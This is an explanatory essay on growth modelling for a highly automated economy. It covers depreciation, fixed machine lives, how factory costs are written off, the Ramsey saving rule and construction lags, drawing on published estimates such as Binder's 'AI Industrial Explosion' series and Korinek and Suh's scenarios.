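The growth equation subtracts δ to account for capital that stops producing. Published depreciation rates are broader because they measure assets' loss of value, and a machine can lose value while working as well as ever. *Accounting for Obsolescence*, an evaluation of US national accounting practice, lists wear and tear, obsolescence, accidental damage and ageing as the causes combined in official depreciation.

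### Wear, retirement and obsolescence

Physical wear reduces a machine's output or raises its running costs. Retirement ends its output. Obsolescence leaves its output unchanged but lowers its price, because buyers can get something better for the same money. For example, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that an AI chip loses value when next year's model appears, even if all its circuits still work.

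*Implications of Geometric Cohort Depreciation* suggests separating wear from obsolescence by comparing machines within a narrow cohort. Two machines of the same model and year use the same technology, so if one produces less than the other, the cause is wear or damage rather than obsolescence.

A calculation that holds technology fixed should include wear and retirement but not obsolescence, since no better machines appear. A forecast with improving technology can include obsolescence if it also includes the better machines that cause it. A chip does just as many calculations after its successor comes out, so subtracting its lost value without adding the successor's extra output would make technical progress look like a loss of capital. Progress does remove capacity when owners scrap working machines to free space or power for newer ones.

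Official data don't separate wear from obsolescence. Poleg, who maintains a dashboard of US economic data, calculates that depreciation in 2024 was 13.7% of the recorded stock of equipment, 2.8% of structures and 24.4% of intellectual property such as software and research. These are accounting ratios and don't measure how often assets fail. Software doesn't wear out, so obsolescence probably explains much of the figure for intellectual property.

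On the same figures, a capital stock of 60% equipment and 40% structures would depreciate by 9.3% a year, close to the 10% assumed for the worked plant. If half of that 10% were obsolescence, the right δ for fixed technology would be 0.05. The plant's doubling time would then fall from 1.7 to 1.5 years if the owners reinvested everything, and from 4.6 to 3.5 years if they reinvested half.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* holds technology fixed but uses the full official depreciation rates, even though it acknowledges that a large share of them reflects obsolescence. Its growth rates are therefore somewhat too low.

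### A constant yearly loss or a fixed life

With a constant depreciation rate, a new machine is as likely to fail this year as an old one. At a rate of 10%, machines last ten years on average, but almost a tenth fail in their first year and 37% are still running after ten years. The opposite assumption is that every machine works at full capacity for exactly L years and then stops.

*On the Dynamic Programming approach to economic models governed by DDE's* gives the capital balance for an AK economy with fixed machine lives. Capital rises by today's investment and falls by the investment made L years ago, because those machines now retire. If owners always reinvest the same share s of output,

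change in capital = sA × (capital now − capital L years ago).

In an economy growing steadily at g, capital L years ago was e^(−gL) times what it is now. Dividing by capital now gives

g = sA(1 − e^(−gL)).

Since g appears on both sides, we solve by trial. For the worked plant, A is 0.5, L is ten years and the owners reinvest everything. Putting g = 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.4966, and putting that back in gives 0.4965, which is close enough to the previous value to stop. The plant grows at about 0.50 a year instead of 0.40.

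| Reinvested share | g with 10% yearly loss | Doubling time | g with ten-year life | Doubling time | Stock retiring each year, ten-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.35% |
| Half | 0.15 | 4.6 years | 0.22 | 3.1 years | 2.7% |
| A fifth | 0 | no growth | 0 | no growth | 10% |

The growth rates differ because a fast-growing stock is young. With full reinvestment, the average machine is 1.9 years old, and very few machines retire this year because those that do were built when the economy was less than a hundredth of its present size. In a stock that isn't growing, the average machine is five years old, a tenth of the machines retire each year, and the two assumptions give the same answer. Under either assumption, growth requires sA to exceed 1/L.

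Real machines don't all last exactly ten years, but the plant still grows at 0.49 if their lives are spread evenly between five and fifteen years. Most of the difference between growth rates of 0.40 and 0.50 comes from machines that fail in their first few years, so early failure rates are more useful to a forecaster than the average life.

Fixed lives also make growth uneven at first. *Vintage capital and the dynamics of the AK model* (Boucekkine, Licandro and colleagues, 2003) describes "replacement echoes", in which a burst of investment causes a burst of retirements one lifetime later. The formula for g gives only the steady rate, without these echoes. At a growth rate of 0.50 a year the echoes would be faint, because the stock would have grown about 140-fold by the time the first batch retires.

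BEA depreciates most types of asset by a constant percentage each year, because this fits resale prices better than equal yearly amounts do. It calculates the percentage by dividing a number called the declining-balance rate by the asset's service life. If the declining-balance rate is 1.5, for example, a machine with a ten-year life depreciates by 15% a year. Taking 1/δ as the service life would give 6.7 years, which is too short.

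Resale prices also fall because a machine has fewer years left, even if it produces as much as a new one. This affects A as well as δ. The plant in the worked example costs $200,000 to build new. Halfway through a fixed life, its value in a net capital stock, which subtracts past depreciation, might be $100,000. Dividing its unchanged output by that figure gives an A of 1.0 instead of 0.5. The fixed-life formula therefore needs capital valued at the cost of building it new.

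*Part 1* takes its capital figures from BEA's net stocks. Where old buildings and equipment still work as well as new ones, this understates how much an economy has to spend on new capacity and makes the growth rates too high. Including obsolescence causes an error in the opposite direction, and published depreciation rates alone aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

### When depreciation decides the outcome

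An extra percentage point of depreciation lengthens the doubling time by less than 3% in an economy growing at 0.40 a year, but by a quarter in one growing at 0.05. An economy can grow that slowly even with full reinvestment if its capital produces little.

A fleet of the AI servers from the earlier payback calculation can grow slowly or very fast, depending on what the servers earn. At today's rental prices, a server takes 5.5 years to earn back its cost after operating expenses, so sA is 0.18 a year even if the owner reinvests everything. With depreciation of 10% a year, the fleet grows at a rate of 0.08 a year and doubles in 8.5 years. With depreciation of 20%, it shrinks. If the servers instead have a fixed life, they have to last more than 5.5 years for the fleet to grow.

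The answer could depend on whether chips wear out or become obsolete. If owners write off chips quickly because better ones are coming, a calculation that holds technology fixed should use the longer time until the hardware fails. But if the chips physically fail within five years, the fleet cannot sustain itself on rental income.

If the same server earns the full wages of the 130 workers it replaces, it pays back its cost in 17 days and sA is 21. Raising depreciation from 20% to 50% a year then adds about four hours to a doubling time of 12 days.

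For a whole economy, δ is the average depreciation rate across types of capital, weighted by their value. If servers make up 1% of the stock, raising their depreciation rate from 20% to 50% raises the average by only 0.3 percentage points. The weights should come from the automated economy, not today's, since replacing offices with machinery would raise the average even if no individual asset wore out faster.

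### Wear that rises with use

An automated factory can run all night, but some of its equipment will then wear out sooner. Growth models have allowed for this since the 1980s. Belousova's thesis on the subject starts the history with work by Greenwood and colleagues in 1988.

We can split depreciation into a part that depends on time, such as corrosion, and a part that depends on operating hours. Suppose 3 of the example plant's 10 percentage points of depreciation depend on time and 7 on use. Doubling its hours then raises A from 0.5 to 1.0 and δ from 0.10 to 0.17. With full reinvestment, growth rises from 0.40 to 0.83. It would reach 0.90 if all depreciation depended on time and 0.80 if it all depended on use. Longer hours raise growth in all three cases because the extra output is much larger than the extra depreciation.

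The official rates that *Part 1* uses depend only on time, so Binder also estimates what happens if all depreciation rises in proportion to output. If labour is free and plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, growth falls by about 2.5 percentage points, from 0.85 to 0.825 a year. This lengthens a ten-month doubling time by about nine days. At the theoretical maximum, where every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, growth falls by about 9 points, from 1.38 to 1.29, and the doubling time lengthens by about two weeks. Growth should actually fall by less than these estimates, because buildings and pipelines weather at much the same rate whether or not anyone uses them.

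### The write-off error

A machine's purchase price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. An economy that doubles every year will need twice as many factories next year, and it has to build the extra ones now. A growth rate calculated from today's machine prices leaves out most of the cost of building them.

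To correct it, let a robot factory have capital worth F and make n robots a year. If the manufacturer writes the factory off over W years, each robot's price includes F/(Wn). In an economy growing at g, factory capital also has to grow at g, and builders have to replace the share δ that wears out. Together these use (g + δ)F of output a year, or (g + δ)F/n per robot. The correct factory cost is therefore

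(g + δ) × W

times the one in the price.

Suppose a robot sells for $30,000 and its factory has $30,000 of capital for each robot it makes per year. Writing the factory off over ten years puts $3,000 of its cost into the robot's price. If the economy doubles every year, its continuous growth rate g is 0.693. Adding 10% depreciation gives a yearly charge of 79% of the factory's capital, or about $23,800 per robot, which is 7.9 times the original $3,000. Replacing the $3,000 with this charge raises the robot's full cost to $50,800.

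Forethought's estimate of how quickly robots could initially double uses a simpler multiplier, the write-off period divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year write-off period and a one-year doubling time, the multiplier is 10 instead of 7.9.

| Doubling time | Write-off period ÷ doubling time | (g + δ) × write-off period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 14.9 |
| 1 year | 10 | 7.9 |
| 3 years | 3.3 | 3.3 |
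| 10 years | 1 | 1.7 |
| No growth | 0 | 1 |

The simpler multiplier overstates the cost of expansion by 44%, because it takes the growth rate to be 1/T instead of 0.693/T. It also omits the cost of replacing worn-out capital, which makes it too low. The two errors cancel at a doubling time of about three years. For an economy that isn't growing, the simpler multiplier is zero, even though factories still have to be replaced.

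The correction amounts to replacing the ten-year write-off period with 1/(g + δ), the average age of the factories in use, which is 1.3 years at yearly doubling. If factories have a fixed ten-year life instead of a constant yearly loss, the yearly charge is g/(1 − e^(−gL)) and the multiplier falls from 7.9 to 6.9. The multiplier is also lower if the robot's price already includes a return on the money invested in the factory. With a 5% return and 10% depreciation, the price already includes a yearly charge of 15% of the factory's capital, so the multiplier is g + δ, or 79%, divided by 15%, which is 5.3.

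The growth rate and the robot's cost depend on each other, so a forecast has to solve for both together. In the most favourable payback example, the robot earned $262,800 a year and had no running costs. The robot's corrected cost is $27,000 + $30,000 × (g + δ), and the fleet's growth rate, g, is $262,800 divided by that cost, minus the depreciation rate, δ. With 10% depreciation, the cost is about $103,000 and the growth rate is 2.44 a year, which raises the doubling time from 4 weeks to 15 weeks. The $27,000 covers parts and materials at today's prices, so the fleet would grow even more slowly if the calculation included the new plant that suppliers need.

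This correction applies to growth rates based on the price of a single machine or the energy needed to build it. It doesn't apply when A comes from the whole capital stock, because K then already includes the factories and adding the charge would count them twice.

### Why fast growth favours cheaper, shorter-lived equipment

The yearly charge of g + δ also affects how durable equipment should be. Suppose engineers can build the plant in the worked example in two ways, both producing $100,000 a year. The durable version costs $200,000 and loses 4% of its capital a year. The lighter version costs $120,000 and loses 14%.

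At 5% growth, the yearly charge is $18,000 for the durable plant and $22,800 for the light one. At 50% growth, the charges are $108,000 and $76,800. The light plant becomes cheaper once growth exceeds 11% a year, because the economy then gains more from the $80,000 saved at the start than it loses by replacing equipment sooner.

If owners reinvest all output, an economy of durable plants grows at 0.46 per year and doubles in 1.5 years, while one of light plants grows at 0.69 per year and doubles in one year. If they reinvest only a fifth of output, the economy of durable plants doubles faster, in about 12 years compared with 26 for light plants.

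Part 3 of Binder's series applies this reasoning to the US input-output tables. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during a machine's 30-year life, so the machine produces almost all of its output when it is a negligible part of the capital stock. Part 3 assumes that firms have chosen the best durability for a 5% interest rate, and uses BEA's depreciation rates to estimate how much faster machines would wear out if they were built more cheaply.

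Without constraints, the model's optimal designs are so flimsy that Binder considers the result very unrealistic. Part 3 therefore limits how far engineers could cut the capital in each type of asset. Foundations still have to carry their loads, and power lines need enough metal for the current. Within these limits, redesign raises the economy's maximum growth rate from 0.68 to slightly under 0.85 a year and shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 10. Both figures include round-the-clock operation, the cost of robots and computing, and construction times shortened by AI. Buildings and other structures provide about half of the gain, and vehicles and machinery much of the rest. Computers have one of the highest limits but add less than 0.005 to the growth rate, because they make up little of the capital.

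The limits are rough estimates that Anthropic's AI model Claude made by listing each asset's main components and judging which ones could be lighter, without any measurements of how such designs perform. Binder expects the total to be more reliable than the individual estimates, since most assets have a core that engineers can't make much lighter, but isn't sure that industry could achieve all of these savings. Part 3 also tries a uniform 10% cut in capital, which Binder thinks is probably conservative.

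## Choosing the reinvested share

In the growth equation g = sA − δ, A and δ are properties of the machines, while the reinvested share, s, depends on what their owners want. Many headline growth figures use s = 1, including Binder's yearly doubling and any growth rate calculated as one over a payback period. These figures are upper limits on growth, not forecasts of how people will behave.

The table applies four values of s to the plant from the earlier examples, which has an A of 0.5, depreciation of 10% and yearly output of $100,000 per worker-equivalent. The last column gives the time until the owners consume more than if they had reinvested only a fifth.

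| Reinvested share | g | Doubling time | Consumption at the start | Time until it passes $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 1.7 years | $0 | never |
| 56% | 0.18 | 3.9 years | $44,000 | 3.3 years |
| 30% | 0.05 | 13.9 years | $70,000 | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 0 | no growth | $80,000 | never |

The capital stock shrinks if the reinvested share, s, is below the break-even share, δ/A, which is 20% here. If the owners reinvest only 10%, they lose 5% of their capital a year and have half as much after 14 years. Just above the break-even share, small changes in s have a large effect on the doubling time. Raising s from 30% to 35% shortens it from 13.9 to 9.2 years, whereas raising s from 95% to 100% shortens it by only six weeks.

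The break-even share depends heavily on A. It would be 36% with the lower value of A from the factory example, 0.28, and 7% with the higher value, 1.35.

### The Ramsey rule

Owners who reinvest 56% instead of 20% consume less for 3.3 years and more ever after. Economists usually model this choice with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who studied the problem in 1928. It depends on two features of people's preferences:

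- *Impatience*, ρ, is the yearly rate at which people discount well-being because it comes later. If ρ is 0.04, well-being a year from now counts about 4% less than the same well-being today.
- The *curvature of utility*, η, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. A 1% rise in consumption lowers that value by η%. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, and if η is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

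Suppose a household postpones a dollar of consumption and invests it. The investment earns A − δ a year after depreciation. Meanwhile, the value of a dollar to the household falls at a rate of ρ because of the wait, and by a further ηg because consumption is growing at g. If the return is higher than ρ + ηg, the household gains by saving more. That lowers consumption now and makes it grow faster, until the two sides are equal:

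A − δ = ρ + ηg, and therefore g = (A − δ − ρ)/η.

The same result follows from the standard utility function, C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption. An extra dollar at time t is worth e^(−ρt) × C^(−η), which falls at the rate ρ + ηg when C grows at g. Once we know g, the capital balance gives the reinvested share, s = (g + δ)/A.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this rule to economies in which machines become able to do every task within 5 or 20 years. They set A to 0.5, δ to 0.10, ρ to 0.04 and η to 2, so

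g = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18,

and s = 0.28/0.50 = 56%. The economy approaches this share in the long run, as people's own work becomes negligible beside that of the machines.

The 18% growth rate is illustrative. Korinek and Suh use parameter values they describe as standard in the literature, and they don't derive A from the cost of robots or factories. With the same machines, the economy could grow 40% a year if nobody consumed anything, so the household's preferences reduce the possible growth by more than half.

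When ρ is small compared with A − δ, the household reinvests roughly 1/η of its output net of depreciation, however productive the machines are. The rule stops working if η is too low. With Korinek and Suh's other values, an η below 0.9 gives a reinvested share above 100%, because the household would always rather consume later.

### Consumption in the input-output estimates

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* applies the Ramsey rule to its own estimates, using the economy's maximum growth rate in place of A − δ. If plants run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, consumption lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years. If plants never stop, consumption lowers growth from 0.95 to 0.57 a year and lengthens the doubling time from nine months to 1.2 years. All four growth rates allow for construction delays and costlier mining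 and energy.

These figures fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.10. The rule gives (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.327 and (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.567, which match the published rates, allowing for rounding in the 0.59. The same values reproduce the results for less intensive use of plants, where growth falls from 0.45 to 0.23 and from 0.55 to 0.30.

Korinek and Suh's household is less impatient than the one in *Part 1*, but its η is higher, and the two differences nearly cancel. The 0.59 economy would grow at 27.5% instead of 32% with Korinek and Suh's preferences, and their economy would grow at 20% instead of 18% with the preferences in *Part 1*. Most of the gap between 18% and 32% therefore comes from assumptions about machines rather than saving.

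Binder gives a 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output, without relying on the Ramsey rule. Since halving the reinvested share at least doubles the doubling time, the same economy would have to double in ten months or less with full reinvestment. An economy that doubled in a year with full reinvestment and lost 10% of its capital annually would take 28 months if it reinvested half. The 20-month figure could still be right if consumer goods need less capital than machinery does, but a one-good formula can't represent that difference.

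### Evidence on curvature and impatience

The table shows what the plant's owners would choose under different preferences. Each cell gives the reinvested share and the doubling time.

| Impatience, ρ | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98%, 1.8 years | 72%, 2.7 years | 59%, 3.6 years |
| 0.04 | 92%, 1.9 years | 68%, 2.9 years | 56%, 3.9 years |
| 0.10 | 80%, 2.3 years | 60%, 3.5 years | 50%, 4.6 years |
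| 0.33 | 34%, 9.9 years | 29%, 15 years | 27%, 20 years |

*Part 1* puts η between about 1 and 2. It cites *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), in which Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed more than 200 economists. The most common answer was 1 and the mean was 1.35. In 2006 Raj Chetty reached a similar figure from how working hours change with wages. If each extra dollar were worth much less to people than the last, they would respond to a pay rise by working much less. Estimates from 33 studies implied an average η of 1, and an η above 2 would require people to cut their hours more sharply than any of the studies found.

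Some of this evidence concerns risk rather than saving. The standard utility function uses one number for both people's dislike of gambles and their reluctance to let consumption vary over time, and Korinek and Suh label η as risk aversion. Only the reluctance to let consumption vary matters in a growth model without risk. The review that *Part 1* cites on this point, *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), covers studies that isolate risk aversion. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad and colleagues found a mean of 1 in economics and 2–7 in finance, but these estimates don't settle the value of η needed here.

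Estimates of η can depend heavily on the measure used. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, asked people about hypothetical choices and found median values from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the type of curvature. With ρ at 0.04, an η of 13.2 would reduce the plant's growth to under 3% a year. Even a good estimate from today's economies might not hold when consumption grows at 18% a year, or 37-fold in two decades.

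The experts' most common answer for impatience was zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). These rates are far below the 4% and 10% in the growth models. But the experts were recommending how governments should weigh the future, and owners of machines may be less patient. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova reviewed laboratory and field experiments in *Individual Discount Rates* and calculated an average of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. If owners were that impatient, the plant would take at least ten years to double, but a rate measured in experiments may be a poor guide to how companies and governments invest.

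### Reasons to save more or less

The Ramsey rule describes a single household with no rivals. Binder argues that competition would push the share higher, because countries and companies that reinvest more soon outgrow the rest. *Part 1* gives the example of two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and grows at 0.80 a year and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much. Forethought adds that rival states will compete to develop military technologies, and that a leading nation could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

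Competition can raise the average reinvested share even if no owner changes behaviour. Suppose half the plants belong to owners who reinvest everything and half to owners who reinvest 30%. The average share is 65% at first. After ten years, the first group has 33 times as much capital as the second, and the average share is 98%. The economy's growth rate approaches that of the owners who reinvest the most, provided they keep reinvesting at the same rate and nobody takes their capital.

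An arms race has a less certain effect, because rivalry speeds up growth only while states compete to build industrial capacity. Weapons don't produce more machines, so they count as consumption in the growth equation. A state that reinvests 80% of the plants' output grows at 0.30 a year. If it diverts 30% of output from factories to weapons, the reinvested share falls to 50% and growth falls to 0.15.

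*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* predicts that new consumer goods will lower the reinvested share. People would spend more once attractive goods were on sale, but expecting those goods later gives them a reason to save now. New products also keep an extra dollar valuable as people get richer, which amounts to a lower η and so raises saving.

The risk of losing the investment is a clearer reason to consume now. If war, political upheaval or another catastrophe has a 6% chance each year of ending the household's prospects, it adds 0.06 to ρ. In Korinek and Suh's example, this reduces the reinvested share from 56% to 50% and growth from 18% to 15%. *Part 1* suggests that rapid AI-driven growth could be unstable enough for such risks to matter.

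Taxes on capital income also lower the return to saving. A 25% tax on the plant's output net of depreciation would cut the owners' return from 0.40 to 0.30. If the government spent the revenue on consumption, such as a basic income, growth with Korinek and Suh's preferences would fall to 0.13 and the reinvested share to 46%. If it built factories with the money instead, growth would not have to fall.

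*Part 2* finds no good reason to trust any one model of saving, and tries a range of reinvested shares for the transition from today's economy. The same approach suits long-run forecasts. A forecaster can report the doubling time at full reinvestment, as a limit, and at 50% or 60%, so that readers can see how much it depends on the share.

### Whether growth needs consumers

Production can keep growing after people have all the goods they want, contrary to a common objection, because businesses also buy output. A steelmaker can buy robots, and a robot maker can buy steel for a new factory, even if no household wants either. Growth is fastest when all output beyond what is needed for replacement goes into new capacity.

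The objection is stronger when it concerns motives. In the Ramsey model, people build factories only because they want to consume more later. If extra consumption eventually became worthless to them, η would rise without limit as they approached that point, and growth would slow to zero. Owners who kept saving without wanting more factories would leave machines idle, which would lower A.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting any new goods. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, which take just over seven years at the 0.32 growth rate in *Part 1* and 13 years at Korinek and Suh's 18%. A hundredfold increase would take 14 years at the first rate and 26 at the second. Growth could therefore end within a few decades because consumers have all they want, but that is no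 reason to expect it to start slowly.

People's wants create demand only if they can pay. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation causes wages to collapse, so people who own no machines would depend on transfers to buy what the machines produce. Without transfers, many of their wants would go unmet, but the economy could still grow if the machines' owners kept reinvesting. Some owners may pursue military power or vast construction projects long after they have all the consumer goods they want. If these goals require more factories, the most ambitious owners could keep the economy growing after everyone else had stopped reinvesting.

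## Allowing for the time it takes to build

Even owners who reinvest everything have to wait for new plant to be built. A payback period counted from the day a machine starts work leaves out this wait, so it makes growth look too fast. The $30,000 robot in the earlier example earns back its price in six weeks. If it starts work three months after its owner pays for it, the owner recovers the money after four and a half months. With that delay and full reinvestment, a fleet of such robots would double in about ten weeks instead of four.

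### The growth equation with a lag

The *construction lag*, L, is the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. Capital that starts work today came out of the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If K counts only working capital and leaves out unfinished plant,

change in capital = sA × (capital L years ago) − δ × (capital now).

As in the equation for fixed machine lives, capital L years ago was e^(−gL) times what it is now, so g = sA × e^(−gL) − δ, or

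(g + δ)e^(gL) = sA.

We can again solve for g by repeated substitution. For the worked plant (A = 0.5, δ = 0.10) with full reinvestment and a one-year lag, we start from the rate without a lag, 0.40. The first step gives 0.5 × e^(−0.40) − 0.10 = 0.235. Substituting 0.235 gives 0.295, and the next two steps give 0.272 and 0.281. The results alternate above and below the answer, 0.28, as they approach it. The lag slows growth as much as raising the plant's price from $200,000 to $264,000 would.

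When the lag is long (for this plant, when L exceeds about 3.7 years), successive guesses get further apart. In those cases, repeatedly substituting into g = ln[sA/(g + δ)]/L, which rearranges the same equation, does converge.

| Lag | g, all reinvested | Doubling time | g, half reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| 3 months | 0.36 | 1.9 years | 0.14 | 4.9 years |
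| 6 months | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 0.13 | 5.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 2.5 years | 0.12 | 5.7 years |
| 2 years | 0.22 | 3.1 years | 0.10 | 6.7 years |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 4.8 years | 0.07 | 9.5 years |

A lag slows growth but can't turn it into decline. When g is zero, e^(gL) is 1, so the break-even share is still δ/A, or 20%.

Waiting for a plant to be built also lowers the return on saving, which gives owners a reason to consume more. With a one-year lag, the plant's return after depreciation falls from 0.40 to 0.28. Under the preferences Korinek and Suh assume, the reinvested share falls from 56% to 49% and growth falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

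Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, gave the first full analysis of an AK economy with such a lag. The economy approaches a single steady growth rate through oscillations, much like the replacement echoes in economies with fixed machine lives. The version in *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) subtracts depreciation from A before applying the lag, so that with full reinvestment ge^(gL) = A − δ. That gives the plant a growth rate of 0.30. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* does the equivalent by delaying additions to the capital stock but not replacements. The equation used here delays both, because replacements take time to build too. Ordering them early doesn't remove the effect of the lag, because the resources then come out of an earlier, smaller output.

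### Short lags and long lags

Without depreciation, the equation is ge^(gL) = sA. If the lag is short compared with the doubling time, e^(gL) is close to 1 and g is close to sA. For example, if sA is 0.5 and the lag is one month, g is 0.48.

Multiplying both sides by L and taking logarithms gives gL + ln(gL) = ln(sA·L). When the lag is long enough that gL is large, ln(gL) is much smaller than gL, so g approaches ln(sA·L)/L. This approximation can be as much as 37% too high, so it is more useful for understanding what drives growth than for calculating it. The productivity of capital is inside the logarithm, while the lag divides the whole expression. The table shows the effect for a lag of one year.

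| sA | g with a one-year lag | Doubling time | Rise in g if machines cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 7.6 years | 85% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 50% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 4.8 months | 26% |
| 100 | 3.39 | 2.5 months | 16% |

Without the lag, halving the cost would double growth in every row. With the lag, a 1% fall in cost raises g by about 1/(1 + gL)%, and a 1% shorter lag raises it by about gL/(1 + gL)%. The two effects are equal when gL is 1, which means the economy doubles 1.44 times during the lag. If it grows faster than that, shortening the lag by 1% raises growth more than cutting the cost by 1%.

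Forecasts of doublings within days or weeks depend heavily on how long capital takes to build. An economy with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a construction lag of L. To double every month with a three-month lag, it would have to reinvest about 67 times the value of its capital each year. A one-year lag raises this to 34,000 times.

### Which delays count

The lag in the equation measures how long resources sit idle, which can differ a lot from the construction time because builders spread their spending over the project. If they spend evenly over a one-year build, the first materials sit idle for a year and the last for almost no time, so the average is six months. *Part 1* therefore puts the effective lag at about half the construction time. For the worked plant, an exact calculation with spending spread over a year gives almost the same growth rate as a six-month lag.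 The rule underestimates the lag when growth is very fast. If the economy doubles four times during the build, the effective lag is 61% of the construction time.

Testing and commissioning time counts in full toward the effective lag, because by then the owner has paid for everything. A one-year build followed by three months of commissioning has an effective lag of nine months, which is half the build time plus all of the commissioning time.

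Time spent waiting for a permit slows growth much less than time spent building, if the wait comes before the spending. The applicant has tied up some land and design work, but the steel and concrete are still available for other projects. In a steadily growing economy, firms could apply for permits years ahead. Permitting lowers the steady growth rate if it holds up a finished plant or limits how many projects can go ahead. It can also delay the changeover from today's economy, because few firms will have applied in advance.

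Delivery time overstates L when there is a backlog of orders. A customer may wait years for a power transformer that takes about three months to make, because the order spends most of that time in a queue. The backlog exists because there are too few transformer factories, and a growth calculation already includes the cost of building more. Including the wait in L would count that shortage as slow manufacturing.

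Capital prices already include some of the cost of waiting, because investors charge interest during construction. At 5% a year, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the price. Using e^((g − r)L) as the lag factor, where r is the interest rate, avoids counting the interest twice. For the plant in the worked example, with a one-year lag, this correction raises g from 0.28 to 0.29. *Part 1* omits it because its growth rates are far above interest rates.

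### Published growth rates with lags

*Part 1* divides capital into structures and everything else, which it calls equipment, and gives each its own lag. The table shows the growth rates from *Part 1* for an economy that reinvests all its output and runs its plants around the clock except for maintenance, with the cost of robots and computing included.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
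|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 months | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If equipment has no lag, the doubling time rises from 10.5 months with no lag for structures to 12 months with a six-month lag and 17 months with a two-year lag. These are effective lags, so the six-month column describes buildings that take a year to put up if spending is spread evenly over construction. Equipment lags matter about as much as structure lags because each type of capital makes up roughly half of the total. The slowest economy in the table doubles in 18 months, which supports Binder's later statement that doubling takes well under two years even with construction delays, as long as people consume nothing.

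Construction lags reduce growth by a larger percentage in a faster-growing economy. The summary in *Part 1* assumes that equipment takes one month to build and structures take six, and it doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels. The lags then reduce growth by 12% if plants keep their current hours (from 0.51 to 0.45) and by 21% if they never stop (from 1.20 to 0.95).

The third post in the series replaces the two lags with separate ones for each industry. It adds commissioning time for 19 industries, such as chemicals, metals and chip making, and the time to make and ship materials. Steel takes three days to produce, and an advanced chip wafer takes 90. The model then assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory time and cuts physical building times to the fastest anyone has demonstrated. Growth is 0.68 a year, close to the 0.66 in the table above for lags of six months and 1.2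 months. The extra detail therefore changes little by itself, and the result depends more on how fast AI can build.

An average lag can hide the effect of a few slow assets. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, capital with a three-year lag effectively costs six times its price, while capital with a three-month lag costs only 16% more. If a tenth of the stock has the three-year lag and the rest has the three-month lag, that tenth accounts for more than a third of the effective cost.

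*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, instead makes rapid investment more expensive. It sets the timescale for adjusting capital at one year, with a range of six months to two years. One of the studies behind this choice estimated one to three years from British data for 1970–2000, and another found values from 0.1 to 10. These estimates come from economies that grew slowly, and an adjustment cost doesn't capture the wait for a particular factory to open.

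### Can builders match the fastest projects?

*Part 1* puts the current best construction time for large industrial facilities at about six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which it says took 168 days. It suggests that robot crews working around the clock could finish structures in three to six months, which would make the effective lag two to three months.

The Shanghai factory took longer than that. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports 168 working days from permits to finished plant, or almost eight months at five days a week. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) gives the same figure, counting up to the final electrical work. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019), drawing on a Tesla report, gives ten months. *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*, from Lin-gang Special Area, the development zone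 where the factory stands, dates the ground-breaking to January 2019 and the start of production to the end of that year.

If Tesla spent evenly over those months, the effective lag was about half a year. That matches the six months in the summary of *Part 1* but is at least twice the two to three months *Part 1* suggests for robot crews. The difference has little effect on growth at these rates. With a 1.2-month equipment lag, cutting the structure lag from six months to three raises growth from 0.66 to 0.70.

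The Shanghai factory also shows how much construction time depends on the authorities. Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) reports that local officials made concessions on approvals and loans, and that Tesla's Nevada battery factory took twice as long to start production. Even so, The Driven reported that the Shanghai plant was building trial cars in late 2019 while Tesla was still working towards its manufacturing licence. A wait at that stage holds up capital that is already in place. Tesla's next factory in the zone made its first product nine months after construction began, so the speed was repeatable, at least for one company with a supportive local government. This is weak evidence that AI would remove permitting delays where governments or residents object. Binder expects regulation to slow deployment, but argues that construction would move to places that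 allow it.

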